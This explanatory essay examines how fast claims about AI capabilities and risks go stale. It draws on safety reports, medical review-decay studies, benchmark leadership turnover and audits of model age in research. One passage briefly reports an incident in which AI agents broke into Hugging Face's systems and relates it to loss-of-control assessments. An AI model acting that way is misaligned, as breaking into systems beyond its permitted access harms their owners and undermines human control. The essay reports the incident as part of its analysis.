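# How fast claims about AI capabilities and risks go out of date

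## Why statements about AI expire

Governments, companies and researchers rely on assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions. These reports gather evidence on what AI systems can do or the risks they pose, mostly from tests of particular models on particular dates. Developers release new models every few months, so an assessment can be accurate when it is written but misleading by the time somebody uses it.

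One good example is a study of medical advice from chatbots. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reported an Oxford-led experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read short descriptions of patients, drawn from ten that doctors had written. They chose a course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three of the four groups consulted a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

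When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse on this than the group without the models, and chose the right course of action about as often as that group. Part of the problem was that users left out information the model needed, as they did in their first message in 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely.

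The experiment ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024 and tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The paper came out on 9 February 2026, almost sixteen months after data collection ended. By then OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, Axios noted that month in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. The article also cited a study of AI as a therapist, led by a Brown University researcher, which used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

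The measurement is still valid, since people who used those three models in the autumn of 2024 did as badly as Bean and colleagues recorded. The problem is the broader claim that people drew from it. The paper's abstract lists the models by name, but the University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), attributed the risk to "large language models" in general. Reuters (2026) opened its story with the finding that "asking AI" about symptoms works no better than other methods, and named the models only further down. The claim "AI gives wrong health advice" names no model or date, so a reader in 2026 will naturally apply it to the chatbot on their own phone, which may be one that nobody in the experiment used.

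Newer chatbots do not necessarily help patients more. Axios cited no trial that repeated the experiment with later models. Bean and colleagues expected such models to score higher on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Their doubt is reasonable, because the 2024 models could already produce most of the right answers and the failures arose in the exchanges between model and user. So in February 2026 the fair conclusion was that the broad sentence might still be true. The delay does not justify giving up on slow, independent studies. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only other checks on the development of AI systems are internal to the firms.

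### How an assessment is made

An assessment may contain hundreds of claims, each a checkable statement with the evidence behind it. The best-known assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments requested it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its purpose is to tell governments what the evidence shows, so the age of that evidence matters a good deal.

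Work on the second edition began almost as soon as the first was out, with a planning phase from February to July 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on evidence published before its cutoff of December 2025. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior scientific advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers considered all the comments and changed the text where they agreed. They could hardly have drafted and revised 220 pages in the nine weeks between the cutoff and publication, so they must have done some of this work while still gathering evidence. The sections they finished first may therefore rest on older evidence than the cutoff suggests.

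For an annual report, the longest stage is the period after publication, when people read the assessment. If a third edition arrives in February 2027, the newest evidence in the second will be fourteen months old by then.

Claims about AI can go out of date even in the short gap between writing and publication. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, including an abstract reasoning test that many experts had thought out of reach. In a chair's note at the front of the report, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He added that there was no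 public information yet on how o3 performed in real-world use. The note was honest and probably all that the time allowed, but readers had to work out for themselves which of the following two hundred pages it affected.

By the autumn of 2025, the International AI Safety Report team had decided that one report a year was too slow, so it introduced Key Updates, shorter reports on selected topics between full editions. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. That update, published on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for several risks. On 25 November, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced an update on technical safeguards and risk management.

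The chair and the two lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained their reasons at more length in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Their main example was reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. In January 2025 these models were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people were using them daily. They also worried that it was hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI was advancing, because abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become minor items in product announcements. This makes an out-of-date assessment harder to notice, since people don't remember being surprised by what has changed.

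No third Key Update seems to have followed in 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts two since January 2025 on its web page *First key update* (2025), which it revised on 1 June 2026, and no announcement of another had surfaced by early October 2026. The revised page still offered the October 2025 update, by then more than seven months old, as a guide to what AI can do.

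The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, also released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It covered seven broad areas, from the science of AI to child safety. In September the panel produced a much narrower report on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, and on the danger of losing control of them. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* linked that report to an incident in July, when agents, including OpenAI's, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models.

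### Models and the ways of measuring them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, so the models that qualify change over time. Bean and colleagues chose GPT-4o in 2024 as one of three leading models, but by early 2026 it was no longer a leading model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so it can be used to compare models released at different times. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has over 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects. Bengio and colleagues recorded in the first Key Update that the best models answered about 26% of them correctly in August 2025.

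The time horizon measures the length of task that a model can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. In the first Key Update, the leading figure was over two hours of human working time, though the model may take far less. The figure also depends on the success rate required. In the second Report, Bengio and colleagues put the tasks that agents complete "reliably" at about half an hour, which is shorter because the standard is stricter.

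The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fixes the scale by setting OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 155 is more capable than GPT-5 on the combined evidence, even if it scores lower on a particular benchmark.

### Half-life

A claim is stale when newer evidence contradicts it, or changes it enough to alter what a reader should conclude. The half-life of a set of claims is the time after which half of them have gone stale. In the simplest version, which physicists use for radioactive atoms, the rate of loss is constant. If an assessment starts with N₀ good claims and the half-life is H, the number still good after a time t is

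N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/H)

If claims about AI had a half-life of 12 months, 50 out of 100 would still hold after one year and 25 after two. Each claim that still held would have about a 5.6% chance of failing in the next month, however long it had already lasted. Two months after the evidence cutoff, roughly when the second Report came out, about 11 of the 100 would already have failed. The 12-month figure is only an illustration, since no study has yet measured a general half-life for evidence about AI.

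The comparison with atomic decay can mislead, because claims about AI often fail together, while atoms decay independently. The announcement of o3's results affected claims about programming, mathematics, abstract reasoning and science all at once. The Hugging Face incident affected claims about cyberattacks, how well test environments contain agents, and loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had judged in the second Report that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. People did eventually stop the July attack, so that judgement may still hold under their definition. It looks much weaker under the UN panel's looser definition, which requires only that humans be unable to direct, constrain or stop a system reliably.

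When claims fail together, the average loss stays the same, but any single forecast of it is far less reliable. Suppose 100 claims have reached their half-life. If they fail independently, between 40 and 60 will nearly always still hold. If they come in ten groups of ten, and the claims in each group all hold or all fail, the number could easily be anywhere from 20 to 80. An author who checks an assessment may find almost nothing to correct after a few quiet months, and whole chapters to rewrite a few months later.

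The rate also varies. A description of how developers train a neural network will outlast a statement about which model has the best score. Suppose again that there are 100 claims, but half have a half-life of 6 months and the other half have a half-life of 24 months.

| Months since the evidence cutoff | Claims left if all have a 12-month half-life | Claims left if half have 6 months and half have 24 |
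|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 50 | 48 |
| 24 | 25 | 28 |
| 48 | 6 | 13 |

After a year the two sets look nearly the same, and someone who counted only then would report a half-life of about 12 months for both. But by then the mixed set has lost three-quarters of its fast-changing claims and fewer than a third of its slow ones. Revising yearly would be far too late for the fast-changing claims and wasted effort for many of the slow ones.

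Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act too early, and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An out-of-date assessment makes this worse, since readers may mistake old findings for the current consensus. Constant revision is also a problem, because a document like the Report gets its standing from review by dozens of governments and specialists, who cannot repeat it every month. The Key Updates were a compromise that brought a few subjects up to date and left the rest until February. Whether they struck the right balance depends on which parts of an assessment need revising and how soon, a question the team answered by judgement.

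## Sorting claims and defining when one is out of date

Asking what would make each claim out of date helps in deciding which parts of an assessment to revise first. For example, the claim that no model can pass an exam becomes false as soon as one does, while the claim that some model passed it in 2024 can be false only if the result was wrong. The table sorts common claims by what would make them out of date, using partly invented examples. The last column gives rough expectations of how quickly this happens, since nobody has measured it.

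| Claim | Example | What makes it stale | Expected speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has done X | "o3 did well on a reasoning test that many experts had thought out of reach" | Withdrawal or correction of the result | Usually lasts indefinitely |
| No model can do X | "No AI system can complete a week-long software project alone" | One success | Unpredictable, from days to years |
| Model A is best | "GPT-4o is the leading chatbot" | A better model | Weeks to months |
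| The score or horizon is N | "The best models answer 26% of Humanity's Last Exam" | A clearly higher result | Months |
| The trend doubles every N months | "The time horizon doubles every six months" | Several results away from the trend | A year or more |
| Open models trail closed ones by N months | "Open models are six months behind" | A release on either side, or simply time | Months |
| A finding about users or institutions | "People with chatbots choose the right care no more often than people without them" | A new study with later models or different users | Often years |

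Leaving out the model and date turns a lasting claim into one that can go out of date, as with the Oxford experiment on medical advice. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) contrasts a score of 68% for GPT-4o in September 2024 with the sentence "Large language models achieve 68%". Researchers often generalise in this way. *Frontier Lag* (Salahshoor, 2026) estimated that 52.5% (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) of the abstracts in an audit of academic papers drew conclusions about "AI" as a category.

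OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The first figure is still a fair record of GPT-4o, but the claim that "AI solves a third of these problems" would have been too low by a factor of more than two after GPT-5's release. Iacono warns that the prompts and tools also differed, so the newer model may not account for the whole gain.

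A claim about a trend usually stays accurate for longer than a claim about the latest figure, because a single new model rarely changes the average rate much. But if the claimed rate is wrong, forecasts based on it get worse over time. If someone says the time horizon doubles every six months and it really doubles every four, their forecast for a year ahead will be four times the starting value, while the true figure will be eight times.

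The lag between open and closed models can change even when nobody releases anything. Open models can be downloaded by anyone, while closed models run only on services their developers control. If the best open model in July matches the best closed model of January, and closed models have improved since, the lag is six months. If no better open model has arrived by September, it is eight months.

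Findings about people tend to last longer, because people's habits change more slowly than models. But these findings also depend partly on the model, since a chatbot that asked better questions might have helped the participants in the Oxford experiment.

### Why inability claims fail in one direction

"No model can do X" covers every model, along with every way of prompting it or equipping it with tools. One success refutes the claim, and later failures do not restore it. This is because the best result so far is the maximum of all results to date, and a new result can raise a maximum but never lower it:

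best result after a new test = max(best result before, new result)

A claim that the best result is below some level can normally change from true to false only once. A claim that no model can do a task could become true again if researchers withdrew the result that disproved it because the model had seen the answers in training, or if a developer retired the only model that could do the task. "Model A is best" can become true and false many times as developers overtake one another.

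Inability claims also start from weaker evidence than claims of success. A model that fails a test does so with particular prompts, tools and computing power, and it might have passed the same day with a better setup. Small chances of success add up across releases. If each new model had a 5% chance of being able to do X, independently of the others, the claim that models can't do X would have about a 40% chance of proving false within ten releases (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). In practice, the chance per release would tend to rise as models improved.

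As an assessment of AI ages, it increasingly understates what AI can do, even if it was accurate when written. Its statements about what AI has done mostly stay true, but its statements about what AI cannot do become false one by one.

### The age of a model and the currency of a claim

Iacono, who audited 40 studies of AI, distinguishes the age of a study's models, which people often use to judge it, from whether its conclusions still hold. He defines model age as the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's appearance. Claim currency is the extent to which a conclusion is still properly supported after models, tools and products have changed. He points out that a 500-day-old study may still be the best authority on the system it tested, and that a 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead if it is presented as a fact about "AI".

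Iacono sorts claims into four types:

- **Current capability or ranking.** These claims include accuracy scores, leaderboard positions and statements that AI can or cannot do something. They are highly sensitive to a major new model.
- **Behaviour of deployed systems.** This covers what a product refuses to do, how quickly it responds and what it costs. Such claims are also highly sensitive, and can change when a company alters a product without releasing a new model.
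- **Error patterns and mechanisms.** Sensitivity varies, because models may keep making the same kind of mistake while their scores improve.
- **Human and institutional effects.** Trust, learning and adoption often change more slowly, though they still depend on the model.

The second type is a useful addition to the table above. For example, Anthropic reported that it could route requests for its model Claude Fable 5 to another model, Opus 4.8, when the requests set off a safeguard. A tester who recorded only the product's name might not know which model had answered. The first type is too broad for setting update intervals because it includes both "AI can do X" and "AI cannot do X", and a single success makes only the "cannot" claim out of date.

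Iacono says that the taxonomy is "not a validated expiry schedule". He chose the studies by hand and coded them alone, and he leaves open whether different reviewers would sort claims consistently. He also did not test whether the claims he calls highly sensitive go out of date sooner. The "half-lives" in his title are a metaphor, and he does not estimate a general rate of decay.

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, base expiry on the strength of the evidence instead. They suggest that ratings by crowd workers might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study for months and a formal proof indefinitely, but they leave measuring the decay to future work. They also overlook the content of the claim. Even a careful study that identifies the best model goes out of date at the next big release. Their rule of treating expired evidence as "uncertain, not disproved" is more helpful, because that is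 the right status for a claim that nobody has rechecked.

### How medicine measures expiry

Medical researchers have measured how quickly claims in their field go out of date, which AI researchers have so far only proposed to do for theirs. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a question and often pool the results into a single estimate. A large new trial can overturn that estimate. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each assessed a drug, device or procedure, and the median review included 13 studies and 2,663 participants. The researchers looked for new evidence and recorded when it first met one of their signals that a review needed updating.

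They used two quantitative signals, which applied only to a review's primary outcomes or to deaths. One was a result gaining or losing statistical significance. The other was a relative change of at least 50% in the size of the effect. A supplement, *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007), gives the example of a treatment that at first appears to cut the risk of death by 30%. If new trials bring the reduction down to 10%, the effect has shrunk by two-thirds, so the review needs updating.

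The researchers excluded changes in which both p-values lay between 0.04 and 0.06. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. *Changes in Statistical Significance*, another supplement, explains that a move from 0.049 to 0.051 crosses that line but means almost nothing.

For the qualitative signals, they compared the wording of each review with that of major new trials, later meta-analyses (which pool trial results), clinical guidelines and textbooks. Three signals were serious enough that a sponsor would want to retract the review until someone updated it:

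- opposite findings about whether the treatment worked
- harm that outweighed the benefits
- a clearly superior treatment

Lesser signals included benefits for new groups of patients, important caveats and a smaller change in how well the treatment seemed to work. To compare wording consistently, Shojania and colleagues used a five-point scale from "definitely effective" through "uncertain" to "definitely ineffective". They counted a move of one point as a major change and a move of two or more as an opposite finding.

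One case involved albumin, a blood protein that hospitals gave to critically ill patients. A 2001 review found that it caused one extra death for every 17 patients who received it. Three years later, a trial with 6,933 patients found no difference in deaths. According to *Examples of Systematic Reviews with Qualitative or Quantitative Signals for Updating*, adding the new evidence lowered the estimated relative risk of death from 1.68 to 1.04, where 1 means no effect.

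Of the 100 reviews, 57 showed a signal that they were out of date. Median survival, the time by which an estimated half had shown a signal, was 5.5 years from publication (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). But 23% showed one within two years, 15% within one year, and 7% by the time they were published. A constant rate with a half-life of 5.5 years would give 22% within two years, 12% within one year and zero at publication, so it fits the two-year figure well but doesn't account for the reviews that were already out of date at publication.

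The starting date also affects how quickly a review appears to go out of date. Shojania and colleagues found that only 4% of reviews had a signal for updating within a year of the end of their literature search, compared with 15% of the same reviews within a year of publication. The second figure is higher because new evidence could also appear between the search and publication. For AI assessments, the evidence cutoff is the better starting date because measuring from it includes the delay before publication.

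Reviews on cardiovascular topics showed signs of being out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others, and reviews whose original trials disagreed with one another did so at about twice the rate. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a suggested median survival of just under three years in fields that publish a lot of research. The same method can be applied to AI, but these figures don't transfer directly because AI models change as well as the evidence about them.

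### Survival curves and censoring

When the study ended, 43 of the 100 reviews had not signalled, so nobody knew how long they would last. Statisticians call such cases censored. A survival curve shows the share of claims still good at each point in time, and it can include censored claims for as long as somebody was watching them. The usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a claim goes stale, the share still good is multiplied by

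1 − d/n

where d is the number of claims that went stale at that time and n is the number under observation just before.

The table shows five invented claims. Claims A, C, D and E come from one assessment, which a researcher follows for 18 months after its evidence cutoff. Claim B comes from a newer assessment, so the researcher has only four months of observations for it when the study ends. Months count from each claim's own cutoff.

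| Month | What happens | Claims under observation just before | Share still good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evidence cutoff | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | A, on which model is best, goes stale | 5 | 100% × 4/5 = 80% |
| 4 | Observation of B, on the best score in a test, ends with the claim still good | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | C, that no model can do a certain task, goes stale | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 9 | D, on the lag of open models, goes stale | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
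| 18 | Observation of E, on users, ends with the claim still good | 1 | 27% |

The share first falls to 50% or lower at month 9, so the half-life is nine months. Leaving out the censored claims would have left lifetimes of two, six and nine months, with a median of six. Treating B and E as stale on the last day of observation also gives six. Both shortcuts underestimate the half-life because they ignore how much longer the censored claims might hold. Five claims are too few for a reliable answer. For example, if D had lasted until month 15, the half-life would have been 15 months.

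*Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, a protocol for a study of clinical guidelines, measures how long a recommendation stays valid from the start of the original literature search to the publication of the first key new reference. If the recommendation is still valid, the period ends when the update search starts. For AI, that means ending the period when a contradicting result became public, even if the people who wrote the assessment noticed it months later.

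Kaplan–Meier estimates assume that censored claims would have gone stale at the same rate as the rest. This is doubtful for AI if progress is speeding up, since the claims observed for the shortest time come from the newest assessments. A claim also can't be recorded as stale until somebody tests it again. If nobody repeats the Oxford experiment with newer chatbots, its finding about users will be counted as current whether or not it holds for those chatbots.

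Regular searches for new evidence reduce this problem. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) searched weekly for evidence that might affect its COVID-19 guidelines. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) calculated how long 1,182 individual recommendations in those guidelines survived. The median was 739 days overall, 335 days for drug recommendations and 775 days for those on other treatments. That gap is a good reason to calculate a separate half-life for each type of AI claim.

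### Update signals for claims about AI

Most of the medical signals have a reasonable equivalent for AI. The ones below are proposals that nobody has tested.

| Signal in medicine | Possible equivalent for a claim about AI |
|---|---|
| Change in statistical significance | A score crosses a level that the assessment treated as important, such as the human average, by more than the margin of error |
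| Relative change in effect of at least 50% | The score or time horizon rises by half, or the error rate halves, by more than the margin of error |
| Opposite findings | A documented success refutes "no model can do X" |
| Substantial harm | An incident of a kind that the assessment had judged beyond current systems |
| Superior new treatment | A better model replaces the one that the assessment recommends |
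| Important caveat | A result turns out to hold only with certain tools, languages or users |

The 50% rule needs care with percentage scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the August 2025 score was 26%. Raising that score by half would bring it to 39%, but halving the error rate, from 74% to 37%, would bring it to 63%. Near the top of a scale, the error rate changes proportionally more than the score. A model that improves from 90% to 99% raises its score by only a tenth but makes 90% fewer errors. At the bottom, a rise from 2% to 3% on a 100-question test meets the 50% rule, but it is only one more right answer and could easily be luck.

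The five-point scale also adapts well, with "models definitely can" at one end and "models definitely cannot" at the other. A move from "uncertain" to "definitely can" would then be a two-point change, which would invalidate the original claim even though it never said the task was impossible.

Whether a new model should count as a signal depends on the reader. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar problem with drugs. For people who decide which drugs a health plan will cover, a new drug is a strong reason to update a review, but guideline writers may see no need to update for another drug of an established type. A company choosing a chatbot should look again after each major release, but a health ministry that wants to know whether chatbots help patients learns little from a release until someone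 tests the new model with users.

There is some evidence that the medical signals identify reviews that need changing. In *Assessment of a Method To Detect Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, Shekelle, Motala and Johnsen compared a surveillance system's predictions with the changes that later updates made to the reviews' conclusions. Agreement on the priority for updating was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AI signals would need a similar check before anyone relied on them.

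### Loose and strict signals

The same claims can have very different half-lives depending on what counts as out of date. Of Shojania's 100 reviews, 57 had at least one signal for updating, but *Examples of Systematic Reviews with Qualitative or Quantitative Signals for Updating* lists only eight that met the criteria for a potentially invalidating change. If only those eight had counted as out of date, the survival curve would never have come near 50%, so the study could not have reported a median. Scaling the study's actual median of 5.5 years, and assuming a constant rate, gives a half-life of at least 39 years (5.5 × 57 ÷ 8), but that figure is unreliable because the oldest reviews had been out for little more than a decade.

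A single review can also go out of date years earlier by one signal than by the other. A 1995 review found that steroids did not reduce deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within a year, a small new trial changed the pooled result for low doses enough to meet the 50% rule, though the estimated reduction in deaths was still only about one percentage point. The qualitative signal came after 7.1 years, when a major trial found that low doses saved lives in some patients.

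An even looser signal would be any new study. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) examined 204 reviews with an updated main meta-analysis. The updates added new trials to 77 of them, but only eight reported a different conclusion. If AI assessors treated every new paper or model as a signal, they would spend most of their time confirming what they had already written.

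The five invented claims about AI had a half-life of nine months under a loose signal, where any higher score displaced the best model and any reported success ended an inability claim. A stricter signal would require a rival to lead by more than the margin of error, a second team to repeat the success, and the lag of open models to halve or double. Under the stricter signal, claim A goes stale at month 7 instead of month 2, claim C goes stale at month 16 instead of month 6, and claim D is still good at month 18. Claim B has already left observation by month 7, so the share still good falls to 3/4, or 75%, at month 7 and to 75% × 2/3, or 50%, at month 16. The half-life is therefore 16 months.

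For claims about the time horizon, we can calculate how long the signal would take to come. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of k in D × log₂(k) months. With a doubling time of six months, a signal set at a 50% rise would come after about three and a half months, and one set at a quadrupling would come after a year.

A loose signal is suitable for deciding when to recheck a claim, since a false alarm leads only to a little extra checking, but a strict one is better for deciding when to tell readers to stop relying on the claim. Ahmadzai and colleagues allowed for both by grading each conclusion as still valid, possibly out of date, probably out of date or out of date. Someone assessing claims about AI who recorded all four grades could calculate a half-life at each level from the same data. They would need to define the grades before looking at the new evidence,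 so that they couldn't choose the definitions that gave the most convenient answer.

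## How fast models are replaced, and how old evidence is when published

How long a claim about the best AI model stays true depends on how often another model takes the lead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times, starting in February 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

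Many of these changes were small. In Epoch AI's published scores, the median new leader was about two points ahead of the model it replaced, and four of the 17 were less than one point ahead. GPT-5 Pro, for example, took the lead from GPT-5 in October 2025 by 0.3 points. Most scores have a 90% interval several points wide, and only o1-mini and o1, in late 2024, took the lead with an interval that did not overlap the previous leader's. A narrow lead can also disappear later because the index keeps changing. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) that seven newly added benchmarks also feed into the ECI.

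The leading company changes less often than the leading model, because in eight of the 17 changes a company overtook its own model. Going by Epoch's release dates, a company typically kept the lead for about eleven weeks. On the same dates, the claim "OpenAI has the most capable model" was true for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, although no single OpenAI model led for more than three and a half months.

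### How long a material change takes

For most readers, a lead of half a point matters less than whether models have become much more capable. In their audit of academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor used 12 ECI points as the size of one model generation. They compared four pairs of models, none from OpenAI, and found gaps of 9.9 to 16.3 points, with an average of 12.3. Twelve points is therefore a reasonable threshold for a material change, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. One pair of Google models was released about two months apart, while another pair, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, was released almost fifteen months apart.

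The wait depends on how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI estimated that it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A later estimate by Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At these recent rates, a 12-point gain takes about ten months:

12 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 months ≈ 10.3 months

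12 points ÷ 15 points a year × 12 months ≈ 9.6 months

The actual waits have varied more than this because progress comes in jumps. The table uses Epoch's scores to show how long it took for a model to beat an earlier leader by at least 12 points.

| Leader | Score | First model at least 12 points higher | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | o1 (December 2024) | 21 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | o1 (December 2024) | 6 months |
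| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 12 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 10 months |

The first two waits ended on the same day. Scores barely moved for more than a year after GPT-4. Then, within about three months, o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by over six points.

The lead changed hands seven times in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, a period of one generation of progress. An assessor who waited for a 12-point gain before revising a report would have revised it once instead of seven times, but the report would have been wrong about which model led for most of that time.

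### When a developer retires a model

Researchers can still test a model after a better one replaces it, as long as the developer keeps it running. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody else can check published results about it.

Suppose a paper from 2024 reports that a closed model answered 68% of a set of legal questions correctly, and another team gets 85% from its successor in 2026. If the old model is still available, the team can give both models the same test. If it isn't, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from different prompts, tools or marking. They also can't check whether 68% was a fair score for the old model, though it may have been. Open models avoid this problem because anyone who has kept a copy can run it again. Llama 3, one of the three models in the Oxford experiment on medical advice, is open.

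Access to new models can also lapse. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and, according to Iacono, restored access on 1 July.

Even when a model is still available, researchers need to know exactly which version to test. Developers often update a product without changing its name, so "ChatGPT" can refer to different models in different months. Only seven of the 40 studies that Iacono audited gave a dated version or something equally precise. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) used a looser standard, accepting a version number, an access date or a technical setting. Among medical papers that named a model, 67.8% met this standard. Randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and usually count as the strongest evidence, had the lowest rate of any type of original study, at 50%.

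Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, and some trials probably give the model version in the main text. Their conclusion that nobody can attribute half of the randomised evidence to a definite version is therefore too strong. But they are right that nobody can repeat a trial, even in principle, if it gives neither the version nor the date of access.

Retirement can also make a measured half-life too long, because nobody can retest a claim about a model that is gone.

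### Three audits of published evidence

Evidence can already be old when it first appears. Three audits have measured how old, in different ways.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models tested in academic papers with the best models available at the time. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned large language models or products such as ChatGPT, and found 112,303. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they subtracted the ECI score of the most capable model tested from that of the best model available to the public on the date of the test.

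They could calculate this gap for 12,668 papers. The median was 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers ranged from about 1 to 17 points. About one paper in six had no gap, because the researchers had tested the leading model.

One weakness is that the two researchers often disagreed about which model was a paper's main one when they coded a sample by hand. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68, below the 0.80 required by their published plan. The plan also required them to stop and retest their method if they fell short, but they instead switched to a fixed rule of taking the highest-scoring model. The other rules they tried gave medians between 10.45 and 14.01, so the choice of rule doesn't explain the gap.

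Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the lag in quarters between the release of the newest model named in a paper's title or abstract and the paper's publication. They searched 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, that appeared between January 2023 and June 2026, and could calculate the lag for 5,775 of them. If a paper mentioned only "GPT-4", they assumed that the researchers had used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, so the actual lag may have been longer.

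Iacono's audit is much smaller, but he looked at each of the 40 studies individually. They appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and he measured the age of their models in days.

| | Gringras and Salahshoor | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Iacono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 18,574 from many fields | 11,628 from medicine | 40 from many fields |
| Measure | ECI points behind the best model at the time of the test | Quarters from a model's release to publication | Days from a model's release to publication |
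| Overall result | Median of 10.45 points | Mean of 6.08 quarters by mid-2026 | Median of 281 days |
| Preprints | Median of 2.91 points | Median of 1 quarter | Median of 56 days |
| Slower types of study | Journal articles: median of 12.63 points | Randomised trials: median of 7 quarters | Journal articles: median of 395 days |

All three audits found newer models in preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. But Iacono found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. He also found a paper that a journal published three days after accepting it, but whose newest model was already about 287 days old at publication.

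### Whether the gap is growing

Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that the gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period. The models researchers used were therefore improving too, but only about two-thirds as fast as the best available.

The gap did not grow steadily. Its median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. In 2023, the most commonly tested model was GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was already available. In 2024 it was GPT-4, which was still only a few points behind the best model. Reasoning models then raised the top score quickly, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o remained the usual choices. The gap can therefore shrink because progress slows for a while, even if researchers are no quicker to adopt new models.

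In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this increase was inevitable, because if a developer stops updating a family of models, the lag for papers that name that family grows by one quarter every quarter.

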